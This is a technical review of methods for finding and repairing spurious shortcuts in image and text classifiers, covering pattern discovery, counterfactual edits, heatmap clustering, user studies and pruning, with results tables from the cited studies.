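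An average can hide an effect that raises the probability for some inputs and lowers it for others, so the individual differences are worth checking. Testing a property only as present or absent can also mislead. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) gives the example of a drug that helps at ordinary doses but not at an extremely high one, so a trial comparing only zero with the extreme dose would find no effect. Varying the property in steps, such as by making a watermark gradually more opaque, avoids this problem.

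Removing a feature can also have little effect even when the model uses it, because the model can rely on another cue instead. Adding the feature to inputs from other classes is a useful further test. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this when they put the copyright tag from the horse photographs on a picture of a car.

### From 625 text patterns to nine

Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to run this test on text classifiers without a person having to name the suspicious features. For MNLI, they gave GPT-4o 5,000 sentence pairs in small batches, without their labels. They asked it for recurring surface patterns that should not matter to the task, each with a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One of these lines checks whether the second sentence contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never", "not" and "don't".

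GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing near-duplicates left 395, and discarding those with faulty code left 301. Merging similar patterns that applied to mostly the same pairs left 172.

The next step was to find patterns associated with a label. Of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence, 53% were contradictions, or odds of 1.13 to 1. For the other pairs, the share works out to about 28%, or odds of 0.39 to 1. Dividing 1.13 by 0.39 gives an odds ratio of about 2.9.

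With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 such associations to test. If none were real, about 26 would still have a p-value below 0.05. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *i* for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 × i/m

The procedure accepts the first *i* associations, which keeps the expected share of false ones to about 5%. The researchers then checked which associations held again in a separate 30% of the data, and kept the ten with the best combination of odds ratio, coverage of the class and accuracy in predicting the label. They chose the number ten, so it doesn't indicate how many patterns the data contains.

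Before editing anything, they checked whether the model predicted the associated label unusually often for counterexamples, which are pairs with the pattern but a different label. A pattern without counterexamples could not pass this check, because the check relies on the model's mistakes on them. All ten patterns passed, but a developer whose data contain no counterexamples should skip the check.

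To check whether a pattern affected a classifier's predictions, Ravuru and Srivastava used training pairs whose label was the one associated with the pattern. A trained model probably classifies most of these pairs correctly. GPT-4o rewrote each pair to remove the pattern while keeping the label correct. They used the pattern's code to confirm the removal, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the new pair without being shown the intended label. They concluded that the classifier used the pattern if its probability for the associated label fell by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

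The table shows five of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Average change for BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
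| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The totals, nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, were the same in all three training runs. The odds ratio was a poor guide to what the models used. The pattern with the highest ratio was the only one that failed for both models, and the pattern with the largest effect on BERT had a ratio of only 3.49.

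That failure is weak evidence for Ravuru and Srivastava's interpretation that the models don't use the pattern. They had only 27 pairs, and they estimated that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, almost as much as for ordinary negation words, so BERT may well use this pattern too.

Faulty edits could also account for some of the measured effect. A human reviewer checked 50 of the rewritten MNLI pairs and found that 45 had kept their label. If the classifier's probability fell from 100% to zero on the other 10%, the average would drop by ten points, about as much as the effects in the table. The true contribution is probably much smaller, because the faults were subtle, such as "never" becoming "rarely". For the three patterns that only BERT used, the same edits hardly changed RoBERTa's output, so bad edits are unlikely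 to explain BERT's response to those patterns.

The sentiment words that UNMASK found in film reviews all failed the test, although their average odds ratio was about 5. Removing them changed the probability by less than one percentage point on average. This shows that BERT doesn't depend on those exact words, but it may still rely on sentiment words in general. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a review without "terrible" still had to express the same opinion in other words. Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that the model has learned to ignore these correlations is therefore too strong.

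For toxic comments, both classifiers used all ten patterns. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. BERT relies on these words, but most moderators would accept an insult as evidence of toxicity, so a causal effect does not show that a feature is spurious. When patterns occurred together, the edits removed several at once, so each figure is an upper limit for a single pattern. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed only interjections, the effect on BERT was no longer significant.

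### The smallest change that flips a prediction

UNMASK needs a candidate pattern before it can test anything. Counterfactual images make it possible to start from the prediction instead. Software searches for the smallest realistic change to a picture that flips the prediction, and a person looks at what changed. For a picture x, the search finds a new picture x̃ that

minimises d(x, x̃) subject to f(x̃) = ỹ

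where d is a measure of distance and ỹ is a class other than the original prediction. The new picture must also look real, because otherwise the smallest change is usually faint noise that means nothing to a person. Many methods therefore use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to keep the result realistic. For photographs of the retina, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a version that adds signs of disease to a healthy eye but preserves the patient's blood vessels.

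*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) distinguishes between true and false counterfactuals. A *true counterfactual* flips the prediction by changing a feature that should determine the class, such as the shape of the mouth in a smiling face, while a *false counterfactual* flips it by changing something else. If fading a watermark is enough to turn "smiling" into "not smiling", the person in the picture is still smiling and the new prediction is wrong. The search has then exposed a shortcut by starting from a correctly classified picture, without needing a naturally occurring error.

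This method can also find shortcuts that heatmaps don't show, such as reliance on an object's size. In the ovarian follicle data, follicle size correlates with growth stage, but biologists define the stage by the layers of cells around the egg. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) found that counterfactuals for a network trained on these images changed the follicle's size but not the cells.

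Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, uses such pictures to repair the model. A teacher, which can be a person or another model, judges whether each counterfactual is true or false. The false ones go into the training data with the original picture's label, and the model is retrained. On the follicles, average accuracy over the four groups rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. In experiments with squares and watermarked faces, the method still worked when the training data contained no counterexamples, because it generated its own.

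Bender and colleagues also tried a teacher that judged at random, and the model's performance fell to chance. The improvement therefore depends on the judgements and not just on having more pictures.

The choice of search method can also affect how well the repair works. On the squares, the repair raised average accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5% with the newer method, but accuracy stayed at 51.1% with an older one called ACE. ACE tends to change few pixels, so it probably altered the small square and never exposed the model's reliance on the background. On the watermarked faces, the two methods performed almost equally, with ACE reaching 79.4% and the newer method 79.6%.

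A true counterfactual doesn't rule out that the model also uses an undesired feature. If a model uses both hair colour and make-up to recognise blond people, the smallest change that flips its prediction might involve only the hair. It is therefore better to generate several different counterfactuals for each picture.

### Classes with few examples

Hackstein and Bender applied this method to data in which one class, the positives, is much rarer than the other. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the class and appears in half of all pictures. The probability that it is present in all *n* positives, or absent from all of them, is

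2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ

With ten positives, this probability is about 0.002, so among 10,000 independent features of this kind, about 20 would fit every positive by chance. Many negatives help rule out such features, unless they are also rare among the negatives, as a copyright tag may be.

The experiments used 100 or 200 positives and up to 30 times as many negatives. They compared the method with two common remedies for class imbalance, which were training on equal numbers of positives and negatives in each step, and focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model classifies poorly. The table shows the F1 scores with 30 negatives for each positive.

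| Task | Positives | Equal numbers | Focal loss | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 100 | 81.3% | 80.1% | 88.4% |
| Smiling | 200 | 87.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% |
| Male | 100 | 82.2% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Male | 200 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 90.2% |
| Cancer in tissue | 100 | 86.8% | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| Cancer in tissue | 200 | 91.5% | 90.9% | 91.5% |

Counterfactuals helped most when there were only 100 positives, which fits the idea that scarce examples encourage shortcuts. But the formula can't fully explain this, because a perfect match with 100 positives is practically impossible by chance. The shortcuts must have come from weaker coincidences or from real correlations in the data.

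The scores are also only indirect evidence of shortcuts, since Hackstein and Bender don't report what share of the counterfactuals were false. Their teachers were models trained on larger, better-balanced datasets, so some of the improvement may come from what those models learned from the extra data.

### Two accurate models that use different features

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) compares two classifiers that detect whether a person is wearing glasses. One is a ResNet50 trained on CelebA. The other is SWAG, a vision transformer with only its final layers trained on CelebA. Both classified more than 99% of test photographs correctly.

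The Detect method edits artificial faces from an image generator with 9,088 internal channels, many of which control a single visible property, such as the eyebrows or the lighting. Detect selects the channels that most affect the classifier's output and changes them one at a time. If the output score falls by more than 40%, a model that processes both pictures and text compares the original and edited faces and judges whether the glasses changed or only something irrelevant to the task.

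| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test photographs | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential edits that changed the glasses | 329 | 55 |
| Influential edits that changed something else | 86 | 113 |
| Share that changed the glasses | 79% | 33% |

ResNet50 responded mainly to the glasses, but also to the eyebrows and clothing. SWAG responded more often to properties such as the width of the face and the lighting. The accuracy scores did not show this difference.

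Chen and colleagues summarise the result by channel instead of by edit, which gives shares of 65% and 41%. These figures are harder to interpret because some channels counted as both relevant and irrelevant. For SWAG, the two counts total 95, although there were only 60 channels.

They also tried SpRAy on the same task. The eigenvalues suggested nine clusters, but the heatmaps formed a mostly continuous cloud and repeatedly highlighted the area around the glasses. A heatmap of that area cannot easily show whether the model relied on the glasses or the eyebrows, whereas an image edit can change one without changing the other.

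A feature can count as spurious in this study without causing mistakes. For example, a 40% drop in the score, from 10 to 6, lowers the corresponding probability only from 99.995% to 99.75%. Chen and colleagues also define a feature as spurious if a single pair of inputs shows a large enough effect, so a feature can qualify even if its average effect is small.

### When the edit is at fault

An unrealistic edit can change the prediction for reasons unrelated to the suspected feature. If recolouring the tray leaves a jagged edge around the pear, the model may respond to the edge. The wholesaler could check this by using the same tool to repaint the tray in its original blue. If the probability falls as much as it did with the new colour, the drop comes from the editing rather than the colour.

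Edits that change several features at once are harder to deal with. An image generator learns from data in which these features occur together, so it can reproduce the correlation that the test should break. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator asked for a bicycle may also add a car if the two often appear together in its training data.

Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, measured this problem in chest X-rays. The edits were supposed to increase only pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. A separate classifier scored 14 other findings, such as an enlarged heart, from 0 to 1 after each step of the edit. The drift of finding *k* is its average distance from its original score:

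Dₖ = (1/T) Σₜ |vₖ(xₜ) − vₖ(x₀)|

Here x₀ is the original X-ray, xₜ is the version after step *t*, T is the number of steps, and vₖ is the score. With ordinary editing, the median drift was 0.46, and drift tended to be larger for findings that often accompany effusion. Penalising these side effects reduced the median drift to 0.20 and hardly affected the intended change. Some of the drift may come from the scoring classifier, which could confuse findings that usually occur together. But a developer who used the ordinary edits to test a model for effusion could not tell which changes had affected its output.

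People don't always agree on what an edit has changed. Zhou asked two trainee radiologists to rank edited X-rays by severity. Even for the better edits, the rank correlation with the intended order was only 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues collected 1,069 answers from 69 people to check the automatic judgements about glasses, and settled inconsistent answers by majority vote.

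For text, Ravuru and Srivastava tested Qwen3-32B on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, chosen because people disagreed about them. The model matched the majority label 80.3% of the time, but the votes on some pairs were almost evenly split. Editing such a pair cannot clearly show whether the model relies on a shortcut, because if people disagree about whether the edit changed the label, a different prediction could result from a shortcut or be a correct response to the edit.

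## How reliably the methods find an unsuspected fault

Most of the discoveries described so far come from the researchers who developed the method. These discoveries show that a search can succeed, but not how often it fails. To measure how often it fails, researchers plant a fault by adding a spurious feature to the training images of one class, training a model, and confirming that it relies on the feature. They then check whether a method or a person finds the feature without a hint.

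Idahl and colleagues warn that the model in such a test may never learn the planted rule, which would leave no fault to find. To check, they compare its accuracy on the original data with that of a model trained on the original data. Its accuracy should be substantially lower if it learned the rule. The planted feature should also look natural. One earlier experiment inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones, and people would probably spot these words without any explanation. Many studies also show people only inputs that contain the fault, although in practice a developer has to find those inputs first.

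### Confirming a cue and discovering one

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* describes an engineer who receives a finished model for diagnosing knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. To test whether explanations would help her, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on hand X-rays sorted by age group, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They gave the training images of one class a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

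The fault was confirmed with a *spurious score*, the probability that the model switches to the marked class when the cue is added to an image it had assigned to another class. A model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

For attribution maps, Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with an index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They made three main comparisons:

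- **Known cue:** the spurious model's map of a marked image, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the spurious model's map of an unmarked image, compared with the normal model's. A high value means that someone who has only unmarked images would notice little.
- **False alarm:** the normal model's map of a marked image, compared with the same ideal map. A high value means that the map highlights a cue the model ignores.

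The table shows the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image, and Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network.

| Attribution method | Known cue, blur | Known cue, tag | False alarm, tag | Cause for concern, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
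| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps showed the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps resembled the ideal map more closely (0.76) than the spurious model's did (0.71), so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which model was faulty.

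The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. By the rule of thumb that Adebayo and colleagues use, 0.35 to 0.39 is only a weak similarity, so three of the four methods produced rather different maps for the two models. But two normal models trained from different random starting points might also produce different maps, and a map of an unmarked X-ray cannot highlight the tag because the image doesn't contain one.

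The other kinds of explanation had similar problems. TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a named concept, confirmed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but did poorly on the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction, could be falsely reassuring, because the top-ranked images more often came from the correct class when the model was spurious.

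Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and gave the other no warning. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
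|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible cue the user already suspects, but are ineffective for finding a cue the user doesn't know about.

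The medians are slightly more encouraging than this conclusion. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw no explanation rated both the same. The explanations apparently made people uneasy about the spurious model, though a median rating of 3 is unlikely to stop anyone from using it. Influential training images made people doubt both models equally, so they didn't help people choose between the two.

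### Information that people cannot see

A person may fail to find a fault because the explanation contains no sign of it, or because the sign is too subtle. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) separate these possibilities in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the person with a second classifier, which has to decide from an explanation whether the explained model is spurious or normal.

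For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious models and 100 normal ones. They trained the second classifier on the explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on those from the remaining 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the *explainer divergence score*. A score of 50% is no better than guessing and suggests that the explanations contain no usable information about the cue.

The idea comes from information theory. If half of the explanations come from each kind of model, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can achieve, measured in bits, is

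minimum loss = 1 − D(P, Q)

where P and Q are the distributions of explanations from spurious and normal models. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because their classifiers seldom came close to the minimum loss.

The divergence score has a clearer baseline than the similarity index. In a trial with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, and perfect heatmaps scored 1. On the divergence score, the noise heatmaps scored 51% and the perfect ones scored 82%.

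The main experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted cues were a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image. The table shows the scores for heatmaps made with Integrated Gradients. The "unrelated images" had no cue and came from classes that the cue had never accompanied.

| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
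|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Learning a shortcut for one class apparently also changes how a network processes images from other classes, and the change leaves a trace in their heatmaps. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the 3dshapes heatmaps that a person could use, although this is their own judgement and not the result of a user study.

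This is good evidence against the claim that explanations contain no information about unknown cues, but the engineer could not use the method herself. The second classifier needed 140 models that the researchers had already labelled as spurious or normal, and the spurious ones all relied on the same cue, whereas she has one model and does not know what the cue might be. It would be more useful to know whether a classifier trained on models that relied on squares and stripes could recognise one that relied on a hospital tag.

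### What clustering can add

Neither study clustered attribution maps over a whole dataset. Clustering would remove one obstacle that Adebayo and colleagues identify, that the user has to choose an image containing the cue. If a fifth of the images have a tag and their maps form a cluster, a person who looks at a few maps from every cluster will see the tag without having suspected it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the padded strips around the aeroplanes this way after missing them in a manual inspection. Idahl and colleagues also consider clustering promising because it reduces the number of explanations people have to read.

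The other obstacles remain. If the individual maps don't show a blurred background, a cluster of them won't either. Clusters based on relevance inside the network might, and Pahde and colleagues found added brightness with such clusters. A normal model whose maps highlight a tag that doesn't affect its output could also produce a distinct cluster of tags, and only an intervention test would show that this was a false alarm.

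Automatic searches for concepts can also miss cues. Adebayo and colleagues examined a method that cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into concepts. The grouping step cannot find a cue unless the cutting step isolates it as its own segment. The cutting step did this for the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried, and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Retraining with groups from heatmaps

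One way to test clusters without human judgement is to use them to repair the model. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer) computes LRP heatmaps for the validation images and clusters them, much as SpRAy does. It then combines each cluster with each class to form presumed groups, so two clusters and two classes give four groups. Deep Feature Reweighting uses these groups in place of the true ones when it retrains the last layer on balanced data, so nobody has to look at a heatmap or name the spurious feature.

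The table compares worst-group accuracy across methods. GEORGE also creates groups by clustering, but uses the network's last-layer features instead of heatmaps. Group DRO concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss.

| Method | True group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 76.8% | 41.1% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data | 86.7% | 81.1% |
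| GEORGE with reweighting | None | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| ExMap with reweighting | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Validation data | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Just Train Twice, which starts from the model's mistakes, did worse than ordinary training without group labels to tune its settings. ExMap did far better without them and came close to the methods that used the true groups. On three other datasets, ExMap was 1.7 to 6.1 percentage points behind reweighting with the true groups.

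However, heatmaps account for only a small part of the improvement. ExMap scored 0.8 to 2.3 points higher than GEORGE, which clusters features instead, across all five datasets.

The difference was much larger when a model had two shortcuts. In UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of city and country cars, both the background and a second object usually match the type of car. After ordinary training, accuracy on cars where neither matched was 69.0 points below average. GEORGE reduced this gap to 63.4 points and ExMap to 30.7, compared with 14.2 for reweighting with full knowledge of both cues. Using true labels to correct only for the background made the model rely more on the object, and the gap for cars with an unusual object grew from 14.2 to 29.2 points. Repairing one shortcut can therefore make a model rely more on another that the developer has not found.

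These experiments show that the clusters help repair a model, but not that they help a person see what is wrong with it. The presumed groups could be quite inaccurate and still give the rare images more weight. The repair also needs counterexamples in the data, because it cannot balance a group that has no members.

### Clusters compared with the true groups

Delzer and Bender applied SpRAy to the nine models with known faults described earlier, using relevance from layers inside the network, and compared the labels derived from its groups with the true labels. The derived labels were good enough for a repair in only five of the nine cases.

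Each rare group had ten images in the combined training and validation data. The table shows how many images the clustering assigned to the rare groups and how many of these belonged there. The last column is calculated from the percentages that Delzer and Bender report.

| Dataset | Truly rare images | Placed in rare groups | Correctly placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 20 | 21 | 19 |
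| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20 | 42 | 13 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 10 | No usable clusters | – |
| Blond, symmetric | 20 | No usable clusters | – |
| Blond, asymmetric | 10 | No usable clusters | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 20 | 11 (one class only) | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The ninth dataset, Follicles, had larger groups, and between 63.4% and 96.5% of the labels in each group were correct. The result for asymmetric Camelyon17 is less impressive than it looks, because only 71.3% and 64.5% of the labels were correct in the healthy class, where half of the images came from each hospital and guessing would give 50%.

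The clusters were almost perfect for the brightness of a plain background but useless for gender. Surprisingly, they also failed for the watermark on the smiling faces, although SpRAy had found the copyright tag on the horses. Every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied, so the images did not divide clearly into those with the cue and those without it. Delzer and Bender also suspect that the few rare images were too different from one another to form a recognisable pattern.

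Even the successes took a lot of work. Delzer and Bender varied the layer, the number of eigenvectors, the preprocessing and the clustering algorithm, and found that the layer mattered most. Background brightness was clearest in a middle layer, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last two layers they considered. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they plotted the results in two dimensions with several settings and drew the boundaries by hand. The heatmaps' appearance was not a useful guide either, because clear heatmaps of faces led to poor clusters and unattractive heatmaps of squares led to good ones.

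Delzer and Bender knew throughout which spurious feature they were looking for. A developer who didn't would have had many different plots and no way to tell which one showed the fault. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their results, and this is the strongest reason for caution about using SpRAy to search for an unsuspected fault.

In two of the failures, SpRAy picked out features nobody had planned, which a developer looking for unsuspected faults would want to know about. In the Camelyon17 data, it separated a few images with a black bar across part of the picture, all of them in the healthy class. In the Blond data, it often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count these as distractions because they wanted labels for the planned features. The experiments don't show whether the models relied on the bar or the background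 colours.

Wrong labels can also make a repair harmful. Delzer and Bender tested RR-ClArC, which retrains a model to be less sensitive to the direction that represents the spurious feature. On Follicles, it raised the average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy's nearly perfect labels gave a better result than the true ones (86.8% against 79.6%). Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the settings were chosen using only two validation images in each rare group.

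ExMap's results seem to contradict this, since Chakraborty and colleagues found that K-means and spectral clustering worked equally well on Waterbirds. But they tested whether retraining improved, which does not require accurate labels for every image. Delzer and Bender also deliberately made the task difficult by keeping the rare groups so small.

### The right region, the wrong property

A heatmap may highlight the part of the picture that an expert would look at even when the model uses the wrong property of that part. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, found a possible example in photographs of the retina. Doctors recognise glaucoma, an eye disease, partly by examining the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They compare its size with that of the cup, a hollow in its centre. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease.

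Sourget and colleagues trained separate models on whole photographs, on photographs with the disc blacked out, and on photographs showing only the disc. They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a model gives a random diseased eye a higher score than a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.68 with whole photographs, 0.58 with the disc blacked out, and 0.78 with only the disc. Sound models would produce much the same pattern. SHAP, their attribution method, also highlighted the disc and the edge of the picture, where the three cameras in the dataset left different marks.

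They then enlarged the mask around the disc in the photographs of one class at a time. When they did this for the glaucoma images, the disc-only model's AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. This suggests that the disc's apparent size strongly affected the output, but a larger mask also reveals a ring of tissue around the disc, and the model may have responded to that. The models in this test were also trained on masked pictures, in which the disc's outline is unusually prominent. But the heatmap could not have ruled out a reliance on size, since it would highlight the disc whether the model used its size or its cup.

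The same masks exposed a more obvious fault in models that read chest X-rays. Sourget and colleagues trained models to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. For all five, the models trained on whole X-rays did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. Models trained and tested on images with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out still had an AUC of at least 0.74. A radiology resident who examined images with the lungs removed recognised only 2 of the 35 cases of disease, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

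SHAP helped with some of these shortcuts. It showed that the model used pacemakers as well as the heart to detect an enlarged heart. But in X-rays without lungs, it highlighted areas near the edge where nothing explained their importance. Sourget and colleagues suggest that a local explanation may also miss a cue spread over the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

Their results also suggest that clustering a network's activations can be misleading. In the model trained on whole retinal photographs, the activations for a photograph without the disc were almost the same as for the complete photograph (a cosine similarity of 0.97), while those for the disc alone were much less similar (0.69). This is probably because a photograph without the disc still shares most of its pixels with the original, so the similarities don't show that the disc hardly mattered.

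### Shortcuts absent from the inspected inputs

A developer often has far less data than the company that trained the model. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a user who receives a trained model and a small set of images that lack the spurious feature the model has learned to use. The model classifies these images correctly and the heatmaps highlight the relevant features, so the user approves it. But when a photograph of a cat has a copyright tag on it, the model classifies the cat as a horse.

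No amount of clustering can help here, because none of the heatmaps contain the tag. Linhardt and colleagues therefore don't try to find the shortcut. They weaken every part of the network that the approved images hardly use, on the assumption that an unseen shortcut depends on those parts. The simplest version multiplies the activation of each unit *i* by

cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)

where E[aᵢ²] is the unit's average squared activation on the approved images and λ sets the strength of the pruning. Suppose λ is 1. A unit that responds to horses, with an average of 9, keeps 90% of its activation. A unit that responds to copyright tags, with an average of 0.01 because there are no tags in the images, keeps about 1%.

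One unit may respond to both horses and tags, so another version of the method first applies principal component analysis to the activations. It then weakens the directions along which the approved images vary little, instead of weakening individual units.

They tested this with up to 700 approved images per class, all without the spurious feature. To measure the damage the shortcut could do, they added the feature to every test image of every class. On handwritten digits, where 70% of the eights in the training data had a small mark in the corner, the original model lost about 30% of its accuracy. Pruning removed almost all of this loss and reduced accuracy on clean digits by less than 4%.

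The results on skin photographs were more modest. The spurious feature was a coloured patch found in 1.5% of the training images of one kind of mole. The version with principal components was the only method that improved accuracy on images with the patch by more than ten percentage points, and no method completely removed the model's dependence on the patch. Ordinary retraining on clean images, which had no patch, left accuracy on marked images practically unchanged.

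For mountain bikes, where the cue was a grey frame, no method improved accuracy on images with the frame. The frame had only a small effect before pruning, so pruning probably did more harm than good.

Without images that contain the shortcut, the user cannot measure how much pruning helps and must partly guess how strongly to prune. Linhardt and colleagues recommend the strongest setting that lowers validation accuracy by no more than 1% to 5%. Pruning may also remove valid knowledge about rare cases that the approved images don't include. A medical model might lose its ability to recognise an uncommon form of a disease, and the user would not notice because the available images lack that form as well as the shortcut.

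### False alarms and human time

TCAV produced few false alarms in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, but it produced one for the coloured bars of Goyal and colleagues, possibly because bar colour was correlated with class in the training data. This correlation makes the bars the harder test. It also makes them the more realistic one, because a developer who suspects a cue has usually noticed that it correlates with a class.

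The amount of human time needed depends heavily on the task. Neuhaus and colleagues needed less than a minute per ImageNet class, but they could count whatever features they happened to find, and nobody knows how many they missed. Delzer and Bender had to recover one particular feature, and they had to try many settings and draw clusters by hand for a single pair of classes.

Idahl and colleagues argue that evaluations should measure how quickly people find a fault, as well as whether they find it. Clustering could shorten the search for the fault they planted with the word "movie". If the affected sentences formed their own cluster, a reader would need to see only a few explanations from each cluster. But a reader could still miss the sentences if they were scattered among other clusters, as half of the IMDB reviews with ratings were.

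## Models trained without labels, and language models

Nearly all the models described so far learned from labelled examples, so a developer could at least count their mistakes. Many current models first learn from data without class labels, which is called *unsupervised learning*. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered crops of the same photograph. The output is a list of numbers called a *representation*, which developers use as input to small classifiers for other tasks.

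Error-based analysis has even fewer errors to examine when a model is trained without labels, because there is no correct class to compare its outputs with during training. A fault causes visible mistakes only after someone has built a classifier on the model's representation and tested it on suitable data. By then, many other classifiers may have inherited the fault.

### Explaining a similarity

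Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such faults in the representations themselves. A representation has no class score to explain, so they explained why a model treats two pictures as similar. They measured similarity by multiplying the two representations entry by entry and adding up the products:

y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) Φₖ(x′)

Here Φₖ(x) is the *k*-th number in the representation of picture x. Their method, BiLRP, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each of these numbers among the parts of its picture, then multiplies the shares from the two pictures. This gives a score for every pair of parts, one from each picture.

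Suppose two X-rays have the representations (3, 1) and (2, 1), so their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If printed text accounts for 2 of the 3 in the first X-ray and all of the 2 in the second, the two pieces of text together contribute 2 × 2 = 4, which is more than half of the similarity.

Kauffmann and colleagues found this kind of similarity in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. They used its representations to train a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two sources. An older collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) contained no COVID-19 cases, while a newer one on GitHub contained 342 scans with the disease and 193 without.

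The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It was right about every NIH scan in the test set, but its accuracy on the GitHub scans was only 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 GitHub scans without the disease (40%). Including the 45 NIH scans without the disease lowered the false alarm rate to 14%.

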